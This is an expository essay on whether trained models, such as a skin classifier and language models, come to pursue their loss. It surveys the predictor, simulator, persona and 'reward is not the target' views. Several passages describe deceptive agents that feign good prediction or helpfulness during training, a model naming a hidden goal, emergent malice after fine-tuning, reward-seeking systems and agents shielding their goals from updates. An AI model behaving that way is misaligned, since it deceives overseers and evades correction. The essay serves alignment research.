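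He lists several possible objectives. One is to predict the next word, without further conditions. Another is to predict the next word assuming the passage is typical internet text from 2019. A third is to predict the next word assuming the passage is a random sample from the training dataset D, with the weights OpenAI gave to its parts.

The two objectives favour different continuations of a prompt such as the opening of a news report about an event in 2026. The unconditional objective favours the words that follow in the report, while the 2019 objective favours whatever would have followed if somebody had written that opening in 2019, when it would most likely have been fiction.

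Kokotajlo thinks the objective based on D is in some sense the best, because it is closest to what OpenAI did. (He adds that the same reasoning favours an even narrower dataset, containing only the text GPT-3 happened to see.) But this objective doesn't define a best prediction for most prompts. Ignoring the weights, the ideal probability of a word is again its observed frequency, the number of times it follows the prompt in D divided by the number of times the prompt occurs there. Most prompts longer than a sentence or two never occur in D, so for them this is zero divided by zero. These prompts also contribute nothing to the average loss over D, so every possible prediction for them does equally well. And if performance outside D is undefined, GPT-3 can't do badly there, so the inner alignment failure Kokotajlo describes is impossible by definition.

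Replacing D with the training distribution helps only partly. The distribution includes text that OpenAI could have collected but didn't, so many new prompts get a definite answer. But a prompt that would never occur in the distribution still gives zero divided by zero.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that Kokotajlo was asking the wrong question. He would instead ask for GPT-3's "training story", which has two parts. The training goal describes the kind of model the developers hope to get, and the training rationale explains why the training process should produce it. He still finds the older terms useful when developers want a model that optimises a specified objective. He said that most of the optimism about language models rests on the hope that they will generalise in some better way than by optimising predictive accuracy.

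Kokotajlo was reluctant to give up the older terms. He worried that people would use training stories to persuade themselves that a model does what they meant. He also proposed using the ambiguity as an argument. If somebody expects a model to pursue its training objective, one can ask which version they mean, and whether the model might just as plausibly have ended up with another. Another participant accepted the objective based on D and saw no problem with the gap. On this view, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, only about what signal it would have received.

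Hubinger's question is useful for the skin classifier. The hospital's training goal is a model that detects cancer from the appearance of the lesion. Its rationale would be that low loss on expert labels requires this skill, but checking the 50 mislabelled moles is enough to show that the rationale fails. The hospital can discover this without deciding what the classifier "really" wants. Kokotajlo's question also applies. The hospital's file has no label for the new photograph, so "match the labels" has to mean something wider, such as matching what this clinician would write (malignant) or what most clinicians would write (probably benign).

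### Behavioural and internal goals

It's also unclear what it takes for a model to have a goal, apart from what the goal would be about. A system has a behavioural goal if its behaviour can usefully be described as promoting some outcome, whatever goes on inside it. It has an internal goal if it represents an outcome internally and uses that representation to choose its outputs.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this. They put image classifiers in the same category because training optimises them for low error, but they generally don't perform optimisation themselves. Their notion of an internal objective is narrower than the one used here, since it requires the system to search through options and score them against an explicitly represented objective.

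"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring objectives from behaviour, would recover. The paper acknowledges that even a brick has an objective by this definition, namely to do what bricks do. Many objectives can also fit the same behaviour equally well, and the definition doesn't include a rule for choosing which one "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover.

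Two imaginary networks show why the distinction matters for the ruler example. The first contains a ruler detector that raises the logit for "malignant". The second represents the clinician and their habits, and selects its output to agree with what the clinician would write. Both answer "malignant" for the mole beside the ruler, and one could describe both as promoting agreement with the clinician. Only the second has an internal goal of agreeing with the clinician, because it represents the clinician's answer and uses that representation to select a matching output.

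Researchers disagree about how to find internal goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts behavioural definitions of goals with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause actions. It also warns against treating goal-like text from a language model as evidence of goals, since training makes these models imitate people. The paper instead examines the internals of models that write code, and reports that a group of components, the "goal heads", carries information about what the model is about to do. This information counts as an internal goal only if the model also uses it to choose its outputs.

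*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model that consistently fails a behavioural test may lack the skill rather than the goal. Suppose the skin classifier answers "benign" for a mole with a small, blurred ruler in the corner. It may be reporting the truth, or it may be matching the clinician's labels but have missed the ruler. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal activity.

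Probes have problems too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe trained on known examples may not recognise a new implementation. The paper adds that a goal may depend partly on the environment. This applies to the network that represents the clinician, because an internally identical network could instead represent a colleague with exactly the same habits.

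### What each reading predicts for the mole

The table lists the main readings of "motivated by its loss" for the new photograph. It also includes truth-telling, which the hospital wanted, and a learned response with no internal goal.

| Reading | Output for a harmless mole beside a ruler | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the labels in the training file | Undefined, because the photograph isn't in the file | Nothing about new photographs could count |
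| Match the label that this clinician would give | Malignant | Adding a ruler raises the probability of "malignant", but not when the network has information that another clinician will label the photograph |
| Report the true diagnosis | Benign | Adding a ruler makes no difference, and the answers agree with biopsies |
| Keep the number in the loss register low | Malignant during training, if the label is "malignant"; no prediction once training is over | Given the means, the system changes the register even at the cost of matching fewer labels |
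| Respond to rulers, with no internal goal | Malignant | Adding a ruler raises the probability of "malignant" whoever does the labelling, and disabling an internal ruler detector removes the effect |

Researchers already run the simplest of these tests. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) used two images of each of 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, one with surgical ink marks and one without. It also superimposed rulers on the unmarked images. Artificial rulers are a reasonable substitute for real ones, because Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the two in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. Since the lesion stays the same, any consistent change in the output must come from the ruler.

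If adding a ruler moved the skin classifier's probability of "malignant" from 0.02 to 0.98, the classifier could not simply be predicting the true diagnosis. It might be predicting the clinician's label, or it might just be responding to rulers. To distinguish these, the hospital could train a new classifier on photographs stamped with the labeller's initials, including some labelled by a second clinician who ignores rulers. If rulers did not affect its output on the second clinician's photographs, it would look more like a predictor of clinicians' labels. But it might have learned only a more complicated response, to "ruler plus these initials", and the hospital would have to examine its internal workings to find out.

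No experiment of this kind can test whether the classifier cares about the register that stores its loss. The classifier just outputs a probability, and during training this affects the stored loss only through its distance from the label. A model that cared about the register would therefore give the same outputs throughout training as one that cared about the labels, and after training there is no register.

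## The view that the model is a predictor

Many researchers think "predictor" is the best short description of a language model after pre-training. They use the word because training lowered a prediction loss and because they expect the model to keep estimating how a text would continue, even when the text is unlike anything in its training data. This expectation gives them a way to forecast the model's outputs. They disagree about whether such a model also has accurate prediction as a goal.

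### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

People wrote most of the text that language models train on, so one might expect prediction to teach a model only to imitate people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in AI alignment, argues against this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is a line on a web page that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever writes the line can pick 89 and 97 first, multiply them, and put 8,633 in front. A model that receives the text from left to right gets 8,633 and has to find 89. Suppose each number is one token. A model that can't factor, and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, has a loss of 3.04 on the first prime. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. (Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor the products of large primes. His point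 is that being able to write such lines isn't enough to predict them.)

Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A reporter knows what happened before writing the story, and a novelist may revise a sentence for hours, while the model has to assign its probabilities in a fixed number of layers. Even nonsense can be hard to predict, because someone making up a string of silly words can choose any word next. The loss on that word is 13.8 if the model gives it a probability of one in a million, and 1.61 if the model predicts the speaker well enough to give it 20%.

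The same applies to mistakes in the labels. In the ten-copy example, cross-entropy was lowest when the model gave the wrong label a probability equal to its observed frequency. If other features of the input show which annotator will make a mistake and when, a model that uses them gets an even lower loss. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing an error-prone person. She has to work out which errors the character would make, but she doesn't need to be prone to them herself.

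So the loss can keep falling after a model has reached human skill at writing. That is a claim about the training task. One commenter on the post objected that its title makes a claim about the trained model, which the examples don't support. A procedure that lowers prediction loss could produce something other than a predictor, just as the hospital's procedure for detecting cancer could produce a ruler detector. Other commenters disputed Yudkowsky's remark that the task is harder than being a human. They said it's unfair to compare perfect prediction with ordinary human performance, because humans also face tasks that they never do perfectly. This criticism doesn't refute the weaker claim that human-level skill leaves room for a lower loss.

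### What else a language model could be

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) try to infer from the prediction task what kind of model it produces. They first list what a capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, a simulator that imitates one human at a time, and an agent that pursues some proxy for prediction, such as grammatical text. They set these four aside because they are interested in models that can do a wide range of tasks at a human level or above. They argue that predicting people requires some optimisation, which rules out loose heuristics. What a person writes also depends on that person's surroundings, so a model of single authors isn't enough. And an agent that pursues grammatical text will eventually do worse than one that predicts.

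This argument by elimination applies only to very capable models, and its step about heuristics seems to me the weakest. A large enough collection of heuristics might include some that optimise. Smaller models do use shortcuts, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did when they relied on overlapping words.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the remaining candidates using an example from work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the example, a system predicts what a security camera will show in a vault with a diamond in it. If a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the accurate prediction is a picture of the diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show rather than what is in the vault, although it needs some model of the vault to do so.

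A language model's training text also reaches it by a particular route. People write things, some of the writing gets onto the internet, and a developer's programs collect it, filter it and cut it into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this whole route the model's "camera". For the skin classifier, the camera would include the clinician, because the clinician's habit with rulers affects which labels end up in the file. They then ask which camera each candidate tracks and how it gets from that camera to an output.

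| Candidate | What its "camera" shows | How it produces an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minimises its cross-entropy | What the training set would contain, assuming that the model is in training | Selects the output with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent that maximises long-run accuracy | Many prompts over time, with their correct continuations | Selects a policy for the whole period, and may accept a bad prediction now for better ones later |
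| Deceptive agent | Progress towards some other goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Selects whatever serves that goal, which during training means predicting well |
| General inductor | Whatever process might be generating the data, with many hypotheses weighted by the evidence | Averages the hypotheses' predictions |
| Predictive model of the world | A physical process, such as what appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Outputs what that process would probably show next |

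The first and last rows can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that minimises expected cross-entropy and a model that outputs its own estimate will both give 0.7 for the blurred photograph. Their outputs differ when they are estimating different things. Given a prompt about an event in 2026, the agent in the first row estimates how the prompt would continue in a training set that contained it, while the model in the last row estimates what those websites would have shown by 2022. This is Kokotajlo's puzzle about GPT-3's objective again, applied to something inside the model.

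Hubinger and colleagues hope that the model is the last candidate. They also assume that it is a myopic predictor, one that makes each output as accurate as possible without regard to how that output affects later predictions.

### Prompts as evidence

On this view, a prompt is evidence from which the model infers what kind of situation would have produced the text so far. The model then predicts what that situation would produce next.

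Suppose that cardiologists write 80% of the web pages headed "A cardiologist answers", and people selling supplements write the other 20%. For a certain complaint, the cardiologists recommend a standard drug 90% of the time and the sellers 10% of the time. Given the heading and a question about that complaint, a good predictor assigns the drug a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If the page also has a link to an online shop, and such links are 20 times as common on the sellers' pages, the odds that a cardiologist wrote it drop from 4:1 to 4:20. The probability of the drug then drops to about 0.23, although the question is the same and the model has learned nothing new about medicine.

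The user in this example can only supply text in which somebody claims to be a cardiologist, which doesn't guarantee that the author is one. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, because a prompt can specify only what is observed and not the facts behind it. Their example is a prompt that mentions Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If the model has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake, and would then predict quite different text.

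The same account covers prompts that never occur in the training data, for which Kokotajlo found no observed frequency to match. A model that has learned separately about cardiologists, sellers and shops can combine what it has learned to give a definite answer for a page that nobody has written. This makes the predictor view more useful than "match the labels in the file". But the answer depends on how the model extends its camera to new cases, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, its behaviour outside the training distribution could be anything.

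### The simplicity argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue mainly from simplicity that we should expect the predictive model rather than, say, the deceptive agent. Every remaining candidate needs a detailed model of the world to reach a low loss, so they leave the world model out of the comparison and ask how much more it takes to specify what each candidate does with it.

Most goals that a developer might want a model to have need a long specification. "Satisfy human preferences" needs one even in a system that knows all about people, because something has to pick out which facts count as their preferences. A deceptive agent can instead have a very short goal, such as making paperclips, and work out from its world model what the trainers want to see. If training favours short specifications, it may favour the deceptive agent.

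By contrast, "predict the next token" is about as short as a goal can be once the world model is in place, so the deceptive agent has little or no advantage in length.

Hubinger and colleagues make a parallel argument for training runs whose outcome depends on the order in which the model acquires things. The danger there is that a model picks up a rough proxy for the objective, then comes to understand the real objective while it still has the proxy as its goal. It might then pretend. With a simple objective, the model's goal has less catching up to do. Two further points support them. Understanding its own situation as a model in training, which a deceiver needs, helps only a little with predicting most text. And the pre-training loss scores each token separately, so it gives no direct encouragement to care about the distant future. (The model still has to predict people who make long-term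 plans, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that later training could put the machinery for this to another use.)

Hubinger and colleagues also raise a difficulty with their own argument. The goal of prediction has to specify the camera, even in odd cases such as several possible data streams or a future in which no humans collect the data. The simplest arrangement may be a general inductor, which considers every process that could be producing its inputs, including a simulation. Ruling out simulated cameras takes extra specification. A deceptive agent doesn't need any of this for the training data, but it does need a way to track its own goal. The comparison therefore depends on whether that or the predictor's camera is simpler to specify, and Hubinger and colleagues don't claim to know. They suggest that developers collect data as straightforwardly as possible, which would make the predictor's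 camera simpler to specify.

The argument also depends on the claim that training has an inductive bias towards goals with short descriptions. The proofs about gradient descent in linear models concern other quantities, and Hubinger and colleagues don't measure how long a description a goal needs in a real network. I find the argument fairly convincing as a comparison between objectives, because prediction is probably easier to instil than human preferences. It's a much weaker reason to think that any particular model has become a predictor.

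### Predicting without wanting to

Hubinger and colleagues describe a successful predictor as having "internalized the goal" of predicting its camera. Others who hold the predictor view think the goal is unnecessary.

The pseudonymous writer janus popularised this version in 2022, using the word "simulator" for a model that learns the rules by which texts develop. Its defenders compare the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but the student's goals, and any ignorance that leads to a failing grade, belong to the student. Likewise, when a language model writes a dialogue between a detective and a thief, the same parameters produce both characters' lines, and changing a few words in the prompt can make the thief win. It would be strange to attribute either character's goal to the network. Defenders also see no need for a further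 agent that wants the dialogue to be realistic, just as physics needs no agent that wants planets to follow their orbits.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor can predict agents with any goals, a part of this view that they call the prediction orthogonality thesis. A better predictor also doesn't have to predict better agents. For example, an excellent predictor of chess moves will predict blunders when given the record of a game between two beginners.

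Another pseudonymous researcher, porby, offers a definition of what such a model lacks in a 2023 *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism". A system is goal agnostic if it meets two conditions:

- Nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that it acts on whatever its input.
- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable agent that resists correction. (By "negligible", porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, not 0.1%.)

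The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet. Imagine a box with a switch that does nothing in one setting and, in the other, runs a program that tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. The box has no unconditional preferences, since what it does depends on the switch, but half of its settings are catastrophic. A language model is more like a box with a vast number of settings, very few of which run such a program.

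Porby expects broad prediction to produce goal-agnostic models because a preference raises the loss wherever it doesn't fit the data. Suppose a model trains on chess and on antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its chess predictions, so that it gives 10% of the probability to moves that chess players never make, its loss on each chess move rises by about 0.105. Training removes this error, and the preference remains only on antichess inputs. Adding every other game, then novels, arguments, program logs and data from physics experiments, would leave fewer and fewer preferences that all the sources could share.

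This lets porby distinguish "a desire to predict well" from "being the machinery of a good predictor". The calculation about cardiologists is Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence. A system can perform that inference without wanting to, much as a pocket calculator adds without wanting to. If it did want to, we would expect it to try to improve its inference, for example by making one prediction slightly worse so that later text is easier to predict. During ordinary pre-training, this would raise the loss at that position without lowering it later, because the later text comes from the data whatever the model predicts.

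The difference between porby and Hubinger and colleagues is partly verbal. Porby grants that one could describe an ideal predictor as maximising a utility function, as long as the function concerns only how the system maps inputs to outputs. This is an undemanding sense of having a goal, since even a brick could be said to have one. The predictor that Hubinger and colleagues want, like porby's, would not choose its outputs for their later effects. The two accounts differ more substantially about what is inside the network. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor contains some specification of its camera, either written into the weights or as a pointer into its world model, and uses it to choose outputs. On porby's account, there may be no such part.

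Porby's argument has limits, several of which the *FAQ* acknowledges. A predictor that learns only from one person's behaviour would not be goal agnostic, because that person has preferences about the world and nothing in the data would cancel them. A network with a lot of room for computation between input and output could also contain processes that the loss hardly constrains. Far from the training distribution, nothing encourages the model to behave consistently. Porby expects mostly noise there, with scattered regions of agent-like behaviour that have no reason to share a goal. This expectation, like the simplicity argument, is a guess about inductive bias. Porby says that small experiments can't prove future models goal agnostic, but that evidence against goal agnosticism would be a major update.

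Scott Alexander objects to drawing conclusions from the label "next-token predictor". In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argues that the label confuses levels of description. At the level where it fits a language model, he says, humans are predictors too, of their next sensory input. People evidently have goals, so if he's right, the label can't show that a language model has none. Porby's argument, though, depends on the details of the loss and the breadth of the data rather than on the label, and human brains didn't come from a process that scored each prediction separately against a fixed text.

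### The assistant as a character

Few people now use a language model straight after pre-training. Developers fine-tune it to answer as a helpful assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from human ratings. The fine-tuned model may still be a predictor. Alexander writes in an essay on Astral Codex Ten that he used to think ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator, until he read the suggestion that it was still simulating and that the helpful assistant was the character.

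Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop this idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit earlier writers, including janus and Shanahan and colleagues, whose 2023 work treats chatbot conversation as role play. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

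Their most interesting evidence comes from fine-tuning with surprisingly wide effects. When researchers fine-tuned a model to put security holes into code users had asked for, the model also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as inference about a character, like the inference about the cardiologist. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples raise the probability of a malicious Assistant. If this is right, changing what the examples imply about the character should change the result, even when the code stays the same. As this predicts, fine-tuning no longer produced the broad malice when the users' requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

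That result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only teaches the model to copy certain outputs. It's less clear that the explanation has to involve a character. The network might just have learned that unrequested sabotage and hostile language go together in text, which a sceptic could call an association between features.

Other evidence is more anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's answer as a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that fine-tuning encouraged this particular goal, and think the model drew on fictional AIs in its training text. Anthropic goes further in its own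 summary, describing human-like behaviour as the default and saying it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that the Assistant uses the same machinery as other characters. Researchers can split a network's internal activity into "features" that respond to particular concepts. Features found in a pre-trained model usually carry over to the fine-tuned one, and some that respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text make the Assistant sycophantic or secretive when researchers inject them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this shared machinery has goals of its own. The possibilities they describe range from an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons to something like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

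### When fine-tuning might end prediction

Hubinger and colleagues had already named the optimistic assumption the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model is still a predictor after RLHF, and the rewards have acted like a prompt built into the weights. Hubinger's team considered this plausible but uncertain.

The best theoretical support for it comes from a result by Korbak and colleagues about a common form of RLHF, in which the developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's probabilities move away from the pre-trained ones. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

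(pre-trained probability) × e^(reward/β)

which has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pre-trained model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the pre-trained model gives a rude reply a probability of 0.7 and a polite one 0.3, and raters give 1 for politeness and 0 for rudeness. With β = 1, the polite reply rises to 0.54. With β = 0.2, it rises to 0.98, and as β approaches zero it approaches 1. If there are many polite replies with the same reward, their probabilities relative to each other don't change, just as they wouldn't if one had conditioned on the reply being polite.

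The formula describes the best possible outputs under that objective, but not what mechanism inside the network will produce them or whether training will get there. The same two gaps separated Yudkowsky's training task from a trained predictor. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a model might initially predict what a very helpful agent would say, but RLHF no longer trains it to predict anyone else, so further training could remove everything except the imitated agent's own planning, leaving a model that is simply an agent. Second, the condition might take a lot of information to specify. Unlike a user's prompt, a condition that RLHF instils has to be stored in the weights, and "the right sort of helpful agent" may take more storage than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what raters like. Prediction would then lose its advantage in the simplicity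 argument.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the developers may not get the character they had in mind, because a very helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful can receive the same rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning worries Hubinger and colleagues less. It has the same form as pre-training, so they expect a predictor to remain one. Their main exceptions are fine-tuning on the model's own outputs and on examples chosen for high reward, where the data no longer correspond to any natural camera. Porby thought that the values of the fine-tuned character in 2023's assistants may have become partly unconditional, meaning less dependent on the prompt, but that the change was too small to matter much. Porby was more worried about reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, which do little to specify how the model should earn them.

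### Harm from an imitated agent

A goal-free predictor that imitates a fraudster well can write an email that deceives its reader as effectively as a real fraudster's. Likewise, an imitation of an agent with large ambitions can be as effective as the real agent if somebody connects its outputs to tools or follows its advice. Porby concedes this, and says that a strong predictor with only doom-bringing sequences to predict will bring doom. Under goal agnosticism, the model doesn't take on a harmful character by default, so someone has to steer it towards one.

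Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about users accidentally prompting a model to predict the output of another AI. A request for a brilliant research paper from several decades ahead might do this, if the model predicts that AI systems will write the best papers by then. Some of those systems might be malign, and an accurate prediction would include whatever they chose to put in the paper. The user could not check the prediction against the original paper, because it comes from an imaginary future.

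Deliberate misuse is harder still to exclude. In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. A commenter added that even without a malicious user or a malicious character, a very capable system that wants nothing has no wish to avoid accidents, so it might set off something irreversible because nobody had asked it to check the consequences.

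## The view that the loss shapes the model without becoming its goal

A language model has the parameters it has because training lowered a loss. In 2022, Alex Turner and Sam Ringer both argued that a training signal explains how a model came to behave as it does, but that it takes a separate argument to show that the model has the signal as a goal. Both were writing about reinforcement learning, in which a reward plays the role of the loss, and parts of their case don't apply to supervised models.

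### Litter and the reward button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices. It reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He then imagines an AI system that puts litter in a bin, and a person who presses a button to reward it each time it succeeds. His argument that the system probably won't become a reward optimiser runs roughly like this:

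1. Pressing the button triggers an update, which makes the computations behind the system's recent actions more likely to recur in similar situations.
2. Those computations were mostly about litter, such as recognising it and picking it up, because litter was what the system was dealing with.
3. Training therefore strengthens decision-making about litter.
4. If the system later finds out what the button does, it has no reason to press it. No update has strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button, and pressing it would make the system care less about litter.

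Turner limits the argument mainly to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. He accepts that some planning systems would optimise reward, and that a trained agent may develop a secondary interest in reward.

Turner argues that training for high reward selects for systems that want reward, but just as strongly for systems that pursue anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the square and approaching red things. Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs require trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

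### Does a model ever get the reward?

Ringer argues that reward works by selection and not by incentive. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, only the training program uses the reward, to work out which actions to make more likely. Ringer asks us to imagine that the model is conscious. It would wake up with no memories, act for a while and black out, then wake up again slightly altered, without ever encountering a reward. He compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, as opposed to giving a dog biscuits.

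Ringer uses this view to explain a result from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always on the right. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. On Ringer's account this is unsurprising, because "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. It would be puzzling if the agent had wanted the coin in training.

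Some commenters weren't convinced. One pointed out that the biscuit story explains CoinRun equally well. A dog that gets biscuits for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, when the answer is always 6, will learn to put its paw on the 6. CoinRun shows that the training levels didn't distinguish between two behaviours, which is true on either account. Another commenter noted that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either, because the biscuit goes to the stomach and the brain gets chemical signals that rewire it. But a dog can remember past biscuits and expect another, which the basic training loop doesn't allow a model to do.

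Ringer's description doesn't fit every method. Decision transformers, for instance, take reward as an input. Many other systems train a second network to predict reward, and it often shares weights with the network that acts.

### What carries over to supervised learning

A language model is a partial exception to Ringer's point. It never receives the loss, but it does receive each right answer one step late, as part of the text so far. An image classifier doesn't receive the right answers, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

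Turner's claim that training strengthens the computations behind a successful action needs more revision. A reinforcement learning agent has to perform an action before a reward can make it more likely. Suppose a model outputs A with probability p = 0.001 and B otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for A and nothing for B. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to A's logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. If A is instead the label in a supervised example, the slope of the cross-entropy is p − 1, or −0.999, so the push towards A is a thousand times as strong. The supervised model gets this push at every step, while the reinforcement learning agent must first happen to pick A, which takes a thousand tries on average.

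So supervised training can build a computation for an output that the model has practically never produced. Turner acknowledged the difference in the discussion of his essay, writing that supervised learning provides exact gradients towards the desired output. But the label specifies only the output, not how the model should compute it. If a clinician labels a photograph containing a ruler "malignant", training favours any parameter change that raises the probability of "malignant". A ruler detector could raise it, and so could a representation of the clinician's habits.

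Turner argues that a capable agent could protect its goals by avoiding experiences that would change them. In his example, an agent that has been rewarded for getting raspberries stays out of a maze containing a blueberry worth a hundred times as much reward, because getting the blueberry would train it to want blueberries. A critic replied that an agent able to foresee that update could also foresee the reward, and would go for the blueberry. In ordinary supervised training, a model can't avoid experiences this way, because the training program chooses the examples and updates the model whatever it outputs.

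### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favoured organisms that left many descendants, yet it produced animals that pursue food and sex rather than reproductive fitness. In his Astral Codex Ten essay about next-token prediction, Scott Alexander gives the example of a monk whose brain evolved to promote reproduction but who takes a vow of celibacy. He also notes that people doing sums don't think about how the answer will help them reproduce. He argues that a model trained to predict tokens likewise needn't think about prediction when it does a sum.

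He supports this with an interpretability study of how Claude predicts where the next line break will fall. The network tracks quantities such as the number of characters in the line so far. It represents them as positions on helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by what amounts to rotating the helices. Although the task is literally next-token prediction, the mechanism tracks line lengths rather than loss. The study covers only one narrow task, so it can't rule out a more general goal elsewhere in the network.

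Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that pursue it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but they mostly don't pursue it. One counterexample refutes the claim, but it can't show how often training produces a model that pursues what it was selected for, and supervised training differs from evolution in ways that affect the answer.

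The main difference from evolution is that supervised training specifies a target for every example. A passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 targets, and each yields a slope for every parameter. An animal's life yields a number of surviving offspring, which doesn't show which gene or decision was responsible. A taste for sugar could therefore stay in the population even if it sometimes led animals to make bad choices. In supervised training, the gradient pushes against a rough substitute for the target on every example where the substitute gives the wrong output. The substitute can survive unchanged only if it agrees with the targets throughout the training data, so the comparison with evolution is most relevant to inputs outside the training distribution.

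Evolution also works on a genome, which is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, so it produced brains that learn. Training, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that produce the model's outputs. Alexander admits that his analogy mixes up these levels, and thinks the brain's prediction of its sensory input is the closer parallel. That parallel also supports his conclusion, since people doing arithmetic don't feel that they are predicting anything.

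Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, doubts that we can learn much from the human case. He thinks people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. He adds that human brains involve much more than reinforcement learning, so people's failure to pursue reward is weak evidence about systems trained on reward.

### Christiano's doubts

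Christiano's main objection to Turner is that reward and task completion will differ during training itself, unless the designers are extraordinarily careful about the reward. Suppose the person with the button also presses it when the system has only pushed the litter out of sight. A system that understands its situation and chooses actions because it expects them to lead to reward will then get more reward than one that tries to clean up. Christiano expects gradient descent to select these reward-seeking systems over time. The system doesn't have to discover a secret button first, because the difference in reward already arises in its ordinary work.

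He also questioned the idea that updates mostly strengthen what a system is already thinking about. If that were true, he said, it would be surprising that GPT-3 ever got from statistical associations between words to their meanings. Turner replied that updates do create new computations, as when an image classifier emerges from random parameters, but that these are the computations the decision depends on. An agent that learns to solve mazes has to distinguish walls from exits, but the correct turn doesn't depend on the register where a computer stores the reward.

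The skin classifier shows how far Christiano's argument applies to supervised learning. Training clearly favours matching the clinician's labels over giving true diagnoses, but the model can do this just by detecting rulers. For a single quirk like this one, the loss gives no reason to expect a more elaborate mechanism.

A network could be more likely to represent the clinician if the labels reflect many quirks. Suppose the clinician is also too strict about lesions on the hands, too lenient about small ones, and inconsistent late in the day. A network that represents the clinician might account for all of these, and for quirks it had seen only once or twice, more compactly than a long list of separate responses would. Christiano's argument is strongest where the labels depart from the intended task in many connected ways. Even there, it makes it likely that the model's goal is to agree with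 the labeller, not to get a low number in the loss register.

Turner's conclusion is also weaker than his title may suggest. He argues only that reward doesn't become the target by default. He says that it can become the target, and he thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake.

### Favoured models and reachable models

Christiano also wrote that if one model gets a lower loss than another, this is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the first. Turner answered that this argues for why training should arrive at a model but doesn't describe the steps by which it gets there. A small example shows that gradient descent can fail to reach a model with lower loss. Let a model's output be a × b, where a and b are its only parameters, and let the target be 1. The loss, half the squared error, is zero when both parameters are 1. The slope of the loss for each parameter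 has the other parameter as a factor, so if both start at 0, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes them.

If both start at 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.1, the model reaches the solution slowly. Its output is only about 0.03 after 30 steps, and it passes 0.8 after about 55. Engineers who stopped this run at step 30 would have missed the solution, even though its loss was lower than the model's throughout the run.

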